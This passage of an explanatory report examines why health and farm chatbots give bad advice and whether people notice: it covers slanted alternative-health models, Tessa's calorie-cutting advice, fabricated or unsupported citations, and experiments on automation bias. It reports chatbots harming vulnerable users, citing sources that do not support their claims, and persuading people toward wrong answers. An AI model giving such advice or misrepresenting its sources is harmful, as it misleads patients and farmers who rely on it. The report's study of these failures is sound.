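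Adams also advertises knowledge of "disease prevention and reversals / cures". Science Feedback's *Viral copypasta posts mislead about cancer causes and testing* finds no evidence that "detoxes", vitamins or supplements such as curcumin treat cancer, and warns that false hope can delay diagnosis and treatment. The published samples don't include advice on cancer or growing vegetables, so they can't show whether Enoch claims that such treatments work or how good its gardening advice is. Its gardening advice may well be better than its medical advice, since a corpus that is poor on vaccines can still be good on compost.

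### Whether anyone has tested Neo or Enoch

Adams reported results from one test, his own "LLM Reality Check", which has 100 questions about medicine, science, history, nutrition, finance and other subjects. Phi-2 scored 54 points before his training and 79 afterwards. The announcement didn't include the questions or the answers that counted as right. If Adams's beliefs determined the right answers, the 25-point gain shows only that the model's answers moved closer to those beliefs.

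*AHA Leaderboard* (2025), another ranking, has the same weakness on a larger scale. Popular models answer about 1,000 mostly controversial questions, and two other models compare their answers with those of a few selected models, which the leaderboard's maker calls the ground truth. The maker included Adams's Neo models in the belief that they have learned the correct viewpoints on health and herbs. A model therefore scores higher if it agrees with Neo, and Neo's errors count as correct answers. The maker accepts that the ranking is "somewhat subjective".

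Nobody seems to have published an independent, systematic test of either model. *A quack is launching his own AI chatbot in 2024* (Respectful Insolence, 2023), by the surgeon David Gorski, appeared before Adams released his chatbot. Gorski expected Adams to train it on his own websites, which Crikey's later report supports at least in part. Gorski also wondered whether Adams would merely relabel his old search software, but the download pages show that Adams did not. Kremidas-Courtney writes that Neo never corrects falsehoods and only agrees and elaborates, but gives no test results.

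The published samples can't show whether Enoch's fault is agreeing with users or having a slant of its own, because every political prompt already favoured Adams's views. A simple test would be to ask Enoch to explain why climate change is a hoax and then, in a new conversation, why it is real. A model that merely agrees with users would comply both times, while a slanted one would object to the second request.

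It is also unclear how many people use these models. Enoch's model card showed 734 downloads in one month, but people can also use the model on a website, and one company sells phones with it installed. Tangermann reports that the number of Neo downloads is unknown and that promotional videos have had tens of thousands of views.

### Two chatbots that differed from their labels

In 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services opened realfood.gov, a website about its dietary guidelines, and invited visitors to use AI to get "real answers about real food". 404 Media's *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your Rectum* reports that the site's "Ask" box redirected questions to Grok, the general-purpose chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Grok recommended foods for rectal insertion and discussed which part of the human body is the most nutritious to eat.

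Journalists chose those prompts to embarrass the site, and few people looking for a dinner recipe would type them. Still, the responses show that nothing confined the chatbot to the site's subject, whereas standing instructions did this in the surgical study. The department had curated its site's pages, but redirecting visitors to a general chatbot did not make those pages the source of its answers. Visitors may have trusted the chatbot more because it carried a government label.

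Tessa is an older case of a chatbot that was changed after it had been tested. Researchers led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft at Washington University in St. Louis developed it to help prevent eating disorders. It guided users through a short course on body image with replies the researchers wrote in advance, so the curated material was the replies themselves. In a randomised trial with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder, those who used Tessa became less preoccupied with their weight and shape than those who did not. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, then offered Tessa on its website.

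In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, published screenshots in which the chatbot Tessa advised her to lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. The charity withdrew Tessa within days. Cass, the company that ran it, had upgraded it with generative AI, which could compose new answers, but the trial had tested only the scripted version.

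Doctors have long given overweight patients the same advice Tessa gave, and it probably appears many times in the training data of general-purpose models. It was dangerous because Tessa's users were seeking help with eating disorders. It might well have passed a test of factual accuracy, but any specialist in these disorders would have rejected it.

### The sesame fields in Chuzhou

In August 2026, TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* reported on a 67-year-old farmer named Wu in Chuzhou, a city in eastern China. Wu had been wary of AI, but recent experiences had given him confidence in it, so he asked a chatbot what to spray against the weeds and pests in his sesame. It recommended mixing two weedkillers with two other chemicals. He sprayed the mixture over the whole crop, and the seedlings died overnight.

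Experts confirmed that the main mistake was one of the weedkillers, which acts against broadleaf weeds. Sesame is itself a broadleaf plant. The chemical is also meant for targeted spraying. The article calls it "flusulfasulfaether", which looks like a machine translation from Chinese and probably refers to fomesafen, a common soybean weedkiller. The other weedkiller is probably haloxyfop, which kills grasses and spares most broadleaf crops. If these guesses are right, the chatbot may have given Wu a soybean recipe for his sesame, since farmers often use the two together on soybeans. That would be the same kind of swap as the one between the spraying windows for dicamba and 2,4-D.

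TechRadar doesn't name the chatbot, and nothing in its account suggests that it was a specialised farm product. It was probably a general-purpose chatbot, in which case Wu's loss isn't evidence for or against curated farm chatbots, since nobody put his question to one. One such chatbot, Farmer.Chat, left about a quarter of its users' questions unanswered in its first year. If Wu's question had gone unanswered, he would have been annoyed but would not have lost his crop.

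The chatbot displayed a warning that its output might be wrong and asked Wu to verify it. He did not look the mixture up elsewhere or call an agricultural technician before he sprayed. He also apparently did not check whether the weedkiller was suitable for sesame. Afterwards, he asked the chatbot what had gone wrong.

### Clinics, retracted papers and sponsored research

Commercial bias can also enter through sources that look respectable. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a study led by the health scientist Jeremy Snyder. His team tested how six chatbots answer questions about stem cells, such as whether stem cells can cure Alzheimer's disease or help with autism or cerebral palsy. Research on such treatments continues, but many private clinics already sell unproven ones. The team ran 540 queries from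 five cities and collected 5,025 links, about nine per query.

Of these links, 23.4% led to businesses that sell treatments, 49.1% to research institutions and 3.7% to government and other public bodies. The average answer therefore contained about two links to such businesses. The share varied widely between chatbots.

| Chatbot | Links to for-profit providers |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
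| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

All six are general-purpose chatbots, and the differences between them suggest that a developer can keep most sellers out of a chatbot's sources without building a specialised medical product. Grok had the lowest share of sellers among its sources, even though it did badly when powering the government's nutrition page. Both results can hold because choosing sources and refusing unsuitable requests are separate abilities.

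The percentages describe links, not the accuracy of the answers. Many of the businesses made unsupported claims about treating the three conditions, but a chatbot could link to a clinic and still explain that its treatment is unproven. Snyder is concerned that chatbots instead present the information as established fact, with a small link to a source that seems reputable.

The study also found that 17.3% of the for-profit links, or about 200, led to clinics that sell applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people. The researchers had not asked about this therapy, and they believe the clinics published pages about stem cells purely to appear in more searches. A chatbot that searches the web can therefore end up relying on pages written as advertising.

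A chatbot's sources can be limited to scientific papers and still include papers that journals have retracted. MIT Technology Review described this problem in *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025). Weikuan Gu of the University of Tennessee and his colleagues asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. It referred to retracted papers in five answers and advised caution in only three. The magazine tested research search tools with questions based on the same papers, and one of the tools, Consensus, cited 18 of the 21 without mentioning the retractions. That number fell to five after the company added better retraction data.

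Sponsored research is harder to deal with, because most of it is sound enough that no journal would retract it. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review of studies of drugs and medical devices, found that studies paid for by manufacturers were about a third more likely than others to reach favourable conclusions. The review did not examine chatbots, but a chatbot that summarised such papers faithfully would repeat their bias. Removing all of them is hardly an option, since manufacturers pay for many trials of new drugs.

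### Which failures came from the corpus

The best evidence that a bad corpus caused a chatbot's wrong answers comes from changing the text and seeing whether the answers change. Finding a bad corpus and a wrong answer in the same product doesn't prove that the corpus caused the error. Only one of these cases comes close to such a test.

| Case | Did the failure come from the corpus? |
|---|---|
| Retracted papers in Consensus | Yes, since better retraction data removed most of the citations |
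| Links to stem-cell clinics | Yes for the links, uncertain for the wording of the answers |
| Neo and Enoch | Probably for the slant, probably not for every factual error |
| Tessa | Probably not from the curated replies, since the upgrade let it compose others |
| realfood.gov | No, since the site passed questions to Grok |
| Sesame in Chuzhou | Unknown, since the chatbot and its sources are unknown |

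With the stem-cell clinics, a reader can see which pages a chatbot cited, but a citation doesn't prove that the whole answer came from that page, because part of it may have come from the model's training data.

The evidence against Adams's corpus is indirect. He chose the text to change the model's views, his before-and-after scores suggest that the training did change them, and laboratory experiments have shown that slanted text can shift a model's views. But the corpus was not the only influence. One of the Neo models started from a version of Mistral that another developer had already modified to refuse fewer requests. The wording of the prompts may account for some of the worst answers, and standing instructions may also have contributed.

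Anyone with a suitable computer could separate these influences, because the base models are also free to download. They would give Mistral Nemo and Enoch the same system prompt and the same neutral questions, then have experts grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Mistral Nemo would need the usual training to follow instructions, but no training on alternative-health text. The comparison would also show whether Enoch knows more about gardening than the model it was built from.

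## Experiments on whether people notice errors

The farmer in Chuzhou saw a warning that the chatbot might be wrong and sprayed his sesame anyway. In an experiment, researchers know which answers are wrong, so they can count how often people accept wrong answers and how often they reject correct ones.

### Members of the public reading medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where patients ask doctors questions. Four physicians judged whether each answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The team classed an answer as low in accuracy if most of its verdicts were "maybe" or "no", and 44% of the answers fell into this group. In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten answers, drawn from three sets of 30, without knowing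 who had written them.

| Answers | Rated valid | Trustworthy (1–5) | Complete (1–5) | Would follow (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 3.85 |
| HealthTap's doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.68 |

Participants gave the less accurate GPT-3 answers slightly lower marks but still called 87% of them valid. In one example, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. GPT-3 answered that it might, but that this wasn't guaranteed. The doctor answered that it would not, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drain. A lay reader has little reason to doubt GPT-3's answer, which sounds cautious.

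The doctors' low ratings are weaker evidence, because HealthTap's doctors seem to have written in a hurry (one published answer about taping fingers is full of typos) and participants found their answers harder to understand. The "low accuracy" set also included answers that physicians only doubted, so the 87% isn't the share of clearly false answers that people accepted.

### Users who leave out important facts

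Those participants read answers to questions someone else had written. A real user also has to write the question, and can make mistakes in doing so. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, describes a trial led by the Oxford Internet Institute in which 1,298 British adults each received one of ten medical scenarios, such as a common cold or gallstones. People who used a chatbot were no better at working out what was wrong than people without one, according to Hi-News.ru's *Почему ИИ не подскажет вам правильный диагноз, хотя знает больше врачей* (2026), a Russian news report on the trial. The report attributes this to how people talked to the chatbots, not to a lack of medical knowledge in the models.

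Leaving out an important symptom is a different failure from believing a false answer. Suppose a woman with gallstones mentions a stomach ache but not that it comes on after fatty meals. The chatbot may give good advice about indigestion, and every sentence of it would agree with a textbook. A better corpus would not help her, because the software would search it for the wrong thing.

A chatbot can ask users for missing facts. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people compared a chatbot designed to do this with the model it was built from, and found it more helpful and better tailored to them. Their preference doesn't show that its advice was more accurate.

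### Whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser

People might get better at noticing a chatbot's errors after some experience with it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 123 psychology students, who first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability. The students got 49% right, about what guessing would give. Each then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for one answer as persuasively as it could. Depending on the student's group, the model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The students saw the correct answer after each conversation.

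Students with the always-right assistant switched to its answer in 95% of these final conversations. The figure was 80% for the half-right assistant and 61% for the one that had been wrong four times running. To see how much of this could be chance, the researchers assumed that a student with confidence *c* (from 0 to 1) would switch anyway with probability

(1 − *c*) / 2

The researchers had picked questions on which the students were very unsure, so this averaged 40%. The students with the always-wrong assistant noticed that something was wrong, as they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but they still accepted its answers more often than chance would explain.

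The students were no more accurate on the last question after talking to the assistant than before (47% after, 51% before). But their average confidence in their answers rose from 21% to 76%.

In further experiments, some participants never learned the correct answers. They adopted the always-wrong assistant's answer 48% of the time and the always-right assistant's answer 38% of the time, which the researchers found was no real difference. Not learning the answers is closer to everyday use, where people may find out months later, or never, whether the advice was right.

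An ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to defend a falsehood, so these rates are probably near the upper end. More generally, true claims persuaded people better than false ones only when people were already very confident of their own answer. This suggests that people who know a field well should be harder to mislead, and several teams have tested this on doctors.

### Doctors who followed wrong advice

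*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. It tested for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

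Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for their reasoning, while those whose advice contained errors in three cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points. Since the errors were limited to three cases, the loss on those three was probably about twice that. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that flawed advice left the physicians worse off than no advice.

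Experience seems to help people notice an AI's errors, but even very experienced people miss many of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

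### Doctors who ignored good advice

Disregarding a chatbot's correct answers also reduces accuracy, though this mistake attracts less attention than accepting wrong ones. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 alongside their usual resources and found no significant improvement in their diagnoses. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who had only the usual resources. Later trials did find improvements, according to a summary of this research in *AI Consilium* (2026), but doctors with AI still did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

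In the most recent large study, Wu and colleagues used cases from their NOHARM benchmark to see how physicians work with a stronger model. 101 American physicians in general fields such as family and emergency medicine each wrote management plans for six cases. For two cases they could use the internet and reference works but no AI, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked, including clinical AI products. The order varied between physicians. The same automatic grader that had scored the AI systems then scored the 606 plans.

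The physicians did significantly better in both conditions that allowed AI, but they scored below leading models working alone, and many made little use of the help. Those who consulted the AI exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often recommended something appropriate that the physician left out of the plan. If the physicians had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than both they and GPT-5.4 did in those conversations. The physicians must therefore have thought of useful things that the model missed.

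Wu and colleagues suggest that some of the omissions may have been deliberate. Complete plans score higher, and many of the missing actions in the benchmark concern counselling and follow-up, which a busy generalist may not regard as part of the answer. Physicians who used AI did much better than those who did not, but this is weaker evidence than the comparison between conditions, because physicians chose whether to use it, and those who did may have differed in skill or had easier cases.

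### Both mistakes in one experiment

Only one of these experiments used a specialised chatbot with a curated corpus. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and answers with citations. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and sources. They also judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and were told to do so regardless of whether they thought the answer was right.

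The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table covers the decisions in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

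Chanda and colleagues stress the bottom left cell, where physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a wrong answer seemed to have a source behind it. This is a serious weakness in a product whose selling point is its sources.

Physicians lost more correct answers by under-using CORA, though, than by over-relying on it. Across both columns, they failed to adopt its correct answer 61 times and gave up their own correct answer when CORA was wrong 17 times. The published counts also imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of these decisions, so a physician who always copied it would have scored higher than the average physician who used judgement. This does not show that copying would be better for patients, because the scores count every mistake equally and the questions were exam-style, with the options listed.

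### Citations as a reason to trust

The physicians had some reason to trust an answer with a supporting source. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters judged that a source supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. Following the sources was therefore a good policy on average, but it failed badly when a source supported, or only appeared to support, a wrong answer.

The effect on the physicians may be smaller than the table suggests. Nobody assigned good and bad sources at random, and a physician who already finds an answer convincing may rate its source more favourably. The cells for wrong answers also contain only 23 and 25 decisions.

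In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people put ten questions of their own to ChatGPT and rate how far they trusted the replies, which came with no citations, one or five, assigned at random. Some participants got relevant links, while others got random links from earlier participants' questions. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though relevant links raised trust more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

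Participants checked the citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%), where checking meant just holding the mouse over the citation number to see the web address. Answers that people checked got lower trust ratings, perhaps because people check what they already doubt. The study shows that a link can lead people to trust an answer without good reason, but it didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so it doesn't show how many errors people accept as a result.

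### Labels, warnings and tone

A specialised chatbot also carries a label such as "medical AI". Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) tested such a label in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*. They showed 1,502 American adults advice about cholesterol, chest pain and egg freezing, and attributed it to a human nurse, ChatGPT, or an "AI nurse" trained on medical data. Participants found the advice more credible when it was attributed to the human nurse than to either AI. Whether the advice fitted common sense mattered about as much as its source, and sometimes more. People sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent, and the human nurse as less competent, than other participants did. Such a label might therefore be most persuasive to the people a product like Enoch is aimed at.

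But even the advice that went against common sense was accurate, so the experiment can't show whether the label makes people accept errors. Nobody seems to have put a "medical AI" label on both right and wrong answers and compared the effects. Shekar and colleagues came closest, by telling 100 people that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with an AI's help. The labels mostly made little difference, though the "doctor" label raised trust in GPT-3's accurate answers but not in its inaccurate ones.

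The usual short disclaimers seem to do very little. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people received advice from a chatbot that tended to agree with them. A notice that it was an AI had no measurable effect. Warnings about its tendency to agree lowered trust slightly, by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, but had limited effect on how much the advice swayed people.

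*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 500 people that tested a standard disclaimer against a series of cards about the risks of chatbots. Compared with the disclaimer, the cards reduced trust in chatbots for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, and cards specifically about health reduced it further. But the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who understood the technology least trusted chatbots the most and were the most confident about when to rely on them.

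Participants clicked through prepared conversations, so the study didn't test whether they would notice a mistake. A general warning may well make people doubt right answers as much as wrong ones. For the physicians who used CORA, such a warning could have done more harm than good, since they already rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

A warning about a particular answer looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the trial with deliberate errors, tested such a warning on 72 physicians with AI training. They worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a rating and a traffic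 light based on the verdicts of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the general figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which helped.

There is less evidence about tone. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that expressions of uncertainty can change how much people rely on a chatbot. Fluent, assured prose probably makes automation bias worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation persuaded people much more than a bare statement of which answer was correct, but that difference could come from the arguments as much as from the tone.

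### Why missing information is harder to notice

Omissions are harder to notice than false statements because, as Wu and colleagues point out, an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one. If a chatbot recommends ten times the usual dose, a nurse may recognise that the number is odd because she can compare it with what she knows. If it leaves out a blood test, she has to think of the test herself, and the people who can do that are mostly those who least need the advice.

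A careful reader of Enoch's tincture recipe could spot the mismatched quantities, yet check every step without wondering whether pregnant women should take it. Citations don't help readers notice such omissions, because they support only what the text says.

Shekar and colleagues' participants rated the less accurate GPT-3 answers 3.77 out of 5 for completeness, so they had little sense that anything was missing. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a related risk for professionals, a form of automation bias in which clinicians fail to act because the AI did not prompt them to. This matters in medicine, where omissions made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM. Nobody seems to have tested how many readers notice when a warning or a referral is deleted from an otherwise correct answer.

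### Older models and artificial cases

Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3 or GPT-4o, so the losses in these experiments are larger than most users should expect. In the Pakistan trial, half of one group's cases had errors. If a wrong recommendation lowers the score on a case by 28 points, a chatbot that is wrong in 5% of cases would lower the average score by only 1.4 points.

That calculation assumes that people stay equally alert when errors are rare, but they may become less alert. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, when the assistant argued for a false answer in the final conversation after being right four times in a row, it persuaded students 96% of the time. The mammogram experiment also began with a run of correct suggestions. A better chatbot may therefore make fewer errors, but its users may miss a larger share of them.

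Most of the trials with doctors used written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. A doctor in a clinic, unlike one reading a written case, can examine the patient, ask another question or wait for a test. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which software could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The researchers take this as evidence that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments, but the notes would also be hard to tell apart if the doctors had ignored useful assessments.

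Lay users may also be more careful when their own health is at stake. In a survey reported in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025), 30 of the 63 people who had used chatbots for health information said they had followed the advice, a lower rate than for search engines or health websites. But only 12 of them had checked it against another source.

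## Checks a user can make, and which errors they catch

Few people check a chatbot's answers, and those who do may choose a check that can't catch the error. For example, opening a citation can expose an invented dose, but not a dose that comes from an outdated label. There is good evidence about checking citations and about checking whether answers stay the same, because researchers have measured how often citations fail and how often consistent answers are wrong. There is some evidence about asking for contrary evidence and comparing sources. The case for using test questions and asking what is missing rests mainly on reasoning. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who make all these checks reach better decisions.

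### Opening the cited source

A user can check the statement that matters most, such as a dose, by opening the page cited for it and looking for that figure and its conditions. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (Peng and Feng, 2026) separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the particular claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation.

Some sources that chatbots cite don't exist. Researchers in a *BMJ Open* study put 250 questions to five general-purpose chatbots in February 2025 and also asked for lists of ten scientific references. The references had a median completeness score of 40%, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* (BMJ Group calls the figure an average). ScienceAlert reports that none of the 25 lists was fully accurate, with errors ranging from wrong authors and broken links to fabricated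 papers.

Newer products vary widely in the references they give. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, the share of fabricated references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2, while Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. But *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found no fabricated references in lists of up to ten cardiology articles. Fabricated references appeared only in longer lists, all after the eleventh reference, so a short list seems safer.

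A cited page can be real and still not support the claim. SourceCheckup, a method from Stanford, splits a chatbot's medical answer into single statements and uses GPT-4 to check each one against the answer's cited sources. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) reports the first results, from 1,200 questions. When GPT-4 searched the web, up to 30% of its statements were not supported by its sources, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. One answer recommended 360 joules as the starting dose for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current one way. The cited source covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send current both ways and use less energy. Answers to questions from a lay forum were the worst supported, with only 30% fully backed by their sources. The version of the study published in 2025 covered seven models, and *Can Large Language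 Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that 50–90% of the answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited.

AI summaries still cite pages that don't support their statements. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined the AI summaries above the search results. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements that software could check (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims without a citation. One summary included advice for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which was not on any of the cited pages.

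A chatbot that answers from curated sources can still attach quotations that don't fully support its claims. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, with a word-for-word quotation for every claim. The share of claims with an accurate quotation that fully supported them ranged from 13.2% for GPT-4.1 mini to 78.3% for GPT-5 mini. Claude Opus 5 attached accurate quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but they fully supported only 37.1%. When software searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Claude's claims that were fully supported rose to 85.1%. The guidelines did support most of its claims, but the model had quoted too little. A user who finds that a quotation doesn't fully support a claim should therefore read more of the source document before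 rejecting the claim.

Opening the source catches invented references, distorted findings and conditions the chatbot has dropped. It doesn't catch a false statement in the source itself (the cited error in the retrieval formula), and it rarely reveals an omission. This may explain why Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the citations supported a summary and how accurate it was by physicians' criteria. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the summaries lost, and a reader can't find it by checking the statements that are there.

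The user also needs to check who published the cited page. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used a language model to assess 761,495 citations from ten models that search the web. They found that 30.6% distorted the source and 27.1% led to an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. About 21% led to company pages. The two faults tended to occur in different models. GPT-5 distorted the source in 42.3% of its citations and chose an unsuitable source in 8.0%, while the figures for Claude Haiku were 12.3% and 30.1%. A user who checked only whether the page supports the claim would therefore have trusted Claude Haiku too much.

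A model may not have drawn a claim from the source it cites, even when that source supports the claim. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) describes a test of one open model, using deliberately altered documents, in which the model attached up to 57% of citations after producing the answer. This matters little to someone who only wants to know whether a dose is right, but more to someone trying to work out whether a bad answer came from the corpus or the base model.

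### Asking the same question again

A user can ask the same question again in different words, in a new conversation so that the first answer can't influence the second. The user can also reverse the question's assumption, for example by changing "Does this treatment work?" to "Does this treatment not work?" The user then checks whether the conclusion changes, since the wording of the answer nearly always will.

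Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, automated a form of this check. Their software asks a model the same question ten times and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. With *p* for the share of answers in a group, the spread of meanings is

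semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

summed over the groups. For example, a model asked about the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named its correct target, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. If six of ten answers named the first and four the second, the entropy would be 0.67. If all ten agreed, it would be zero.

Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 79% (guessing scores 50%) across 30 combinations of tasks and models. Measuring variation in exact wording instead gave 69%. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong because it learned an error from its training data, which is the error one would expect from a bad corpus. A retrieval chatbot may be wrong even more consistently, because a reworded question will often bring up the same false passage.

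*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra answers from errors that varied. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning, detected the varying errors well, with an AUROC of 82–92%, but scored only 36–54% on the repeated ones. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. Comparing repeated answers may therefore become less useful as models improve, because a larger share of the remaining errors will be repeated ones.

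Repeated answers to medical exam questions can also agree and still be wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight answers to a question agreed on 55–59% of the questions in three collections, and 13.4–22.3% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder collection, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 2, a small model from Google, chose the same wrong option under five styles of prompt on 77 of 200 questions.

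Asking a question again with the opposite assumption reveals only slightly more inconsistency than repeating the original question. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models, two of them medical, the same summaries of clinical trials and asked about treatments in positive and negative terms. The conclusions agreed in 72.0% of these opposed pairs. When the researchers asked the positive question twice, the conclusions agreed in only 76.2% of pairs. Most of the disagreement came from ordinary variation between answers, and the opposite wording added about four percentage points. A user who gets two different conclusions can't assume that the wording caused the change, but still has a good reason not to act on either answer. Getting the same conclusion twice is weak evidence that it is right.

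### Asking questions with known answers

Before relying on a chatbot, users can ask it questions they already know the answers to. A wheat farmer might ask about his own variety, a local pest, a rule that changed this year and a product he has made up. He could also ask about a sick calf, to see whether a chatbot sold for wheat advice declines to answer. No experiment seems to have tested how well a short quiz like this predicts later errors, so the case for it rests on reasoning.

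Users can probably test a chatbot best by asking about rules that have changed or that differ between countries. *AusClinBench* (2026) tested ten models on current Australian clinical policy and traced 153 of their wrong answers. Of these, 66% were superseded Australian rules, 22% were rules from other countries, and 12% were values that no rule contains. Questions whose answers have not changed in 30 years would miss most of these errors. The models answered without searching the web, so a retrieval chatbot could make a different mix of errors.

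A short quiz can expose a bad chatbot but can't show that one is good. If a chatbot is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, it answers *n* questions without a mistake with probability

(1 − *e*)^*n*

A chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time has a 35% chance of answering every question correctly in a ten-question test, and a 4% chance in a 30-question test. These figures assume that the test questions are as hard as the ones the user will ask later. A developer can also change the product after the test, as happened with Tessa.

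Only two of the 250 answers in the *BMJ Open* study were refusals, both from Meta AI, to questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. The questions were worded to draw out misinformation, so one might have expected more refusals. But the study tested general-purpose chatbots on health questions, so it doesn't show how often a specialised chatbot declines a question outside its field. Users have to test that themselves, for example by asking for the rate for a made-up product. If the chatbot confidently gives one, its confidence about real products is weak evidence that those answers are right.

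### Asking for the strongest contrary evidence

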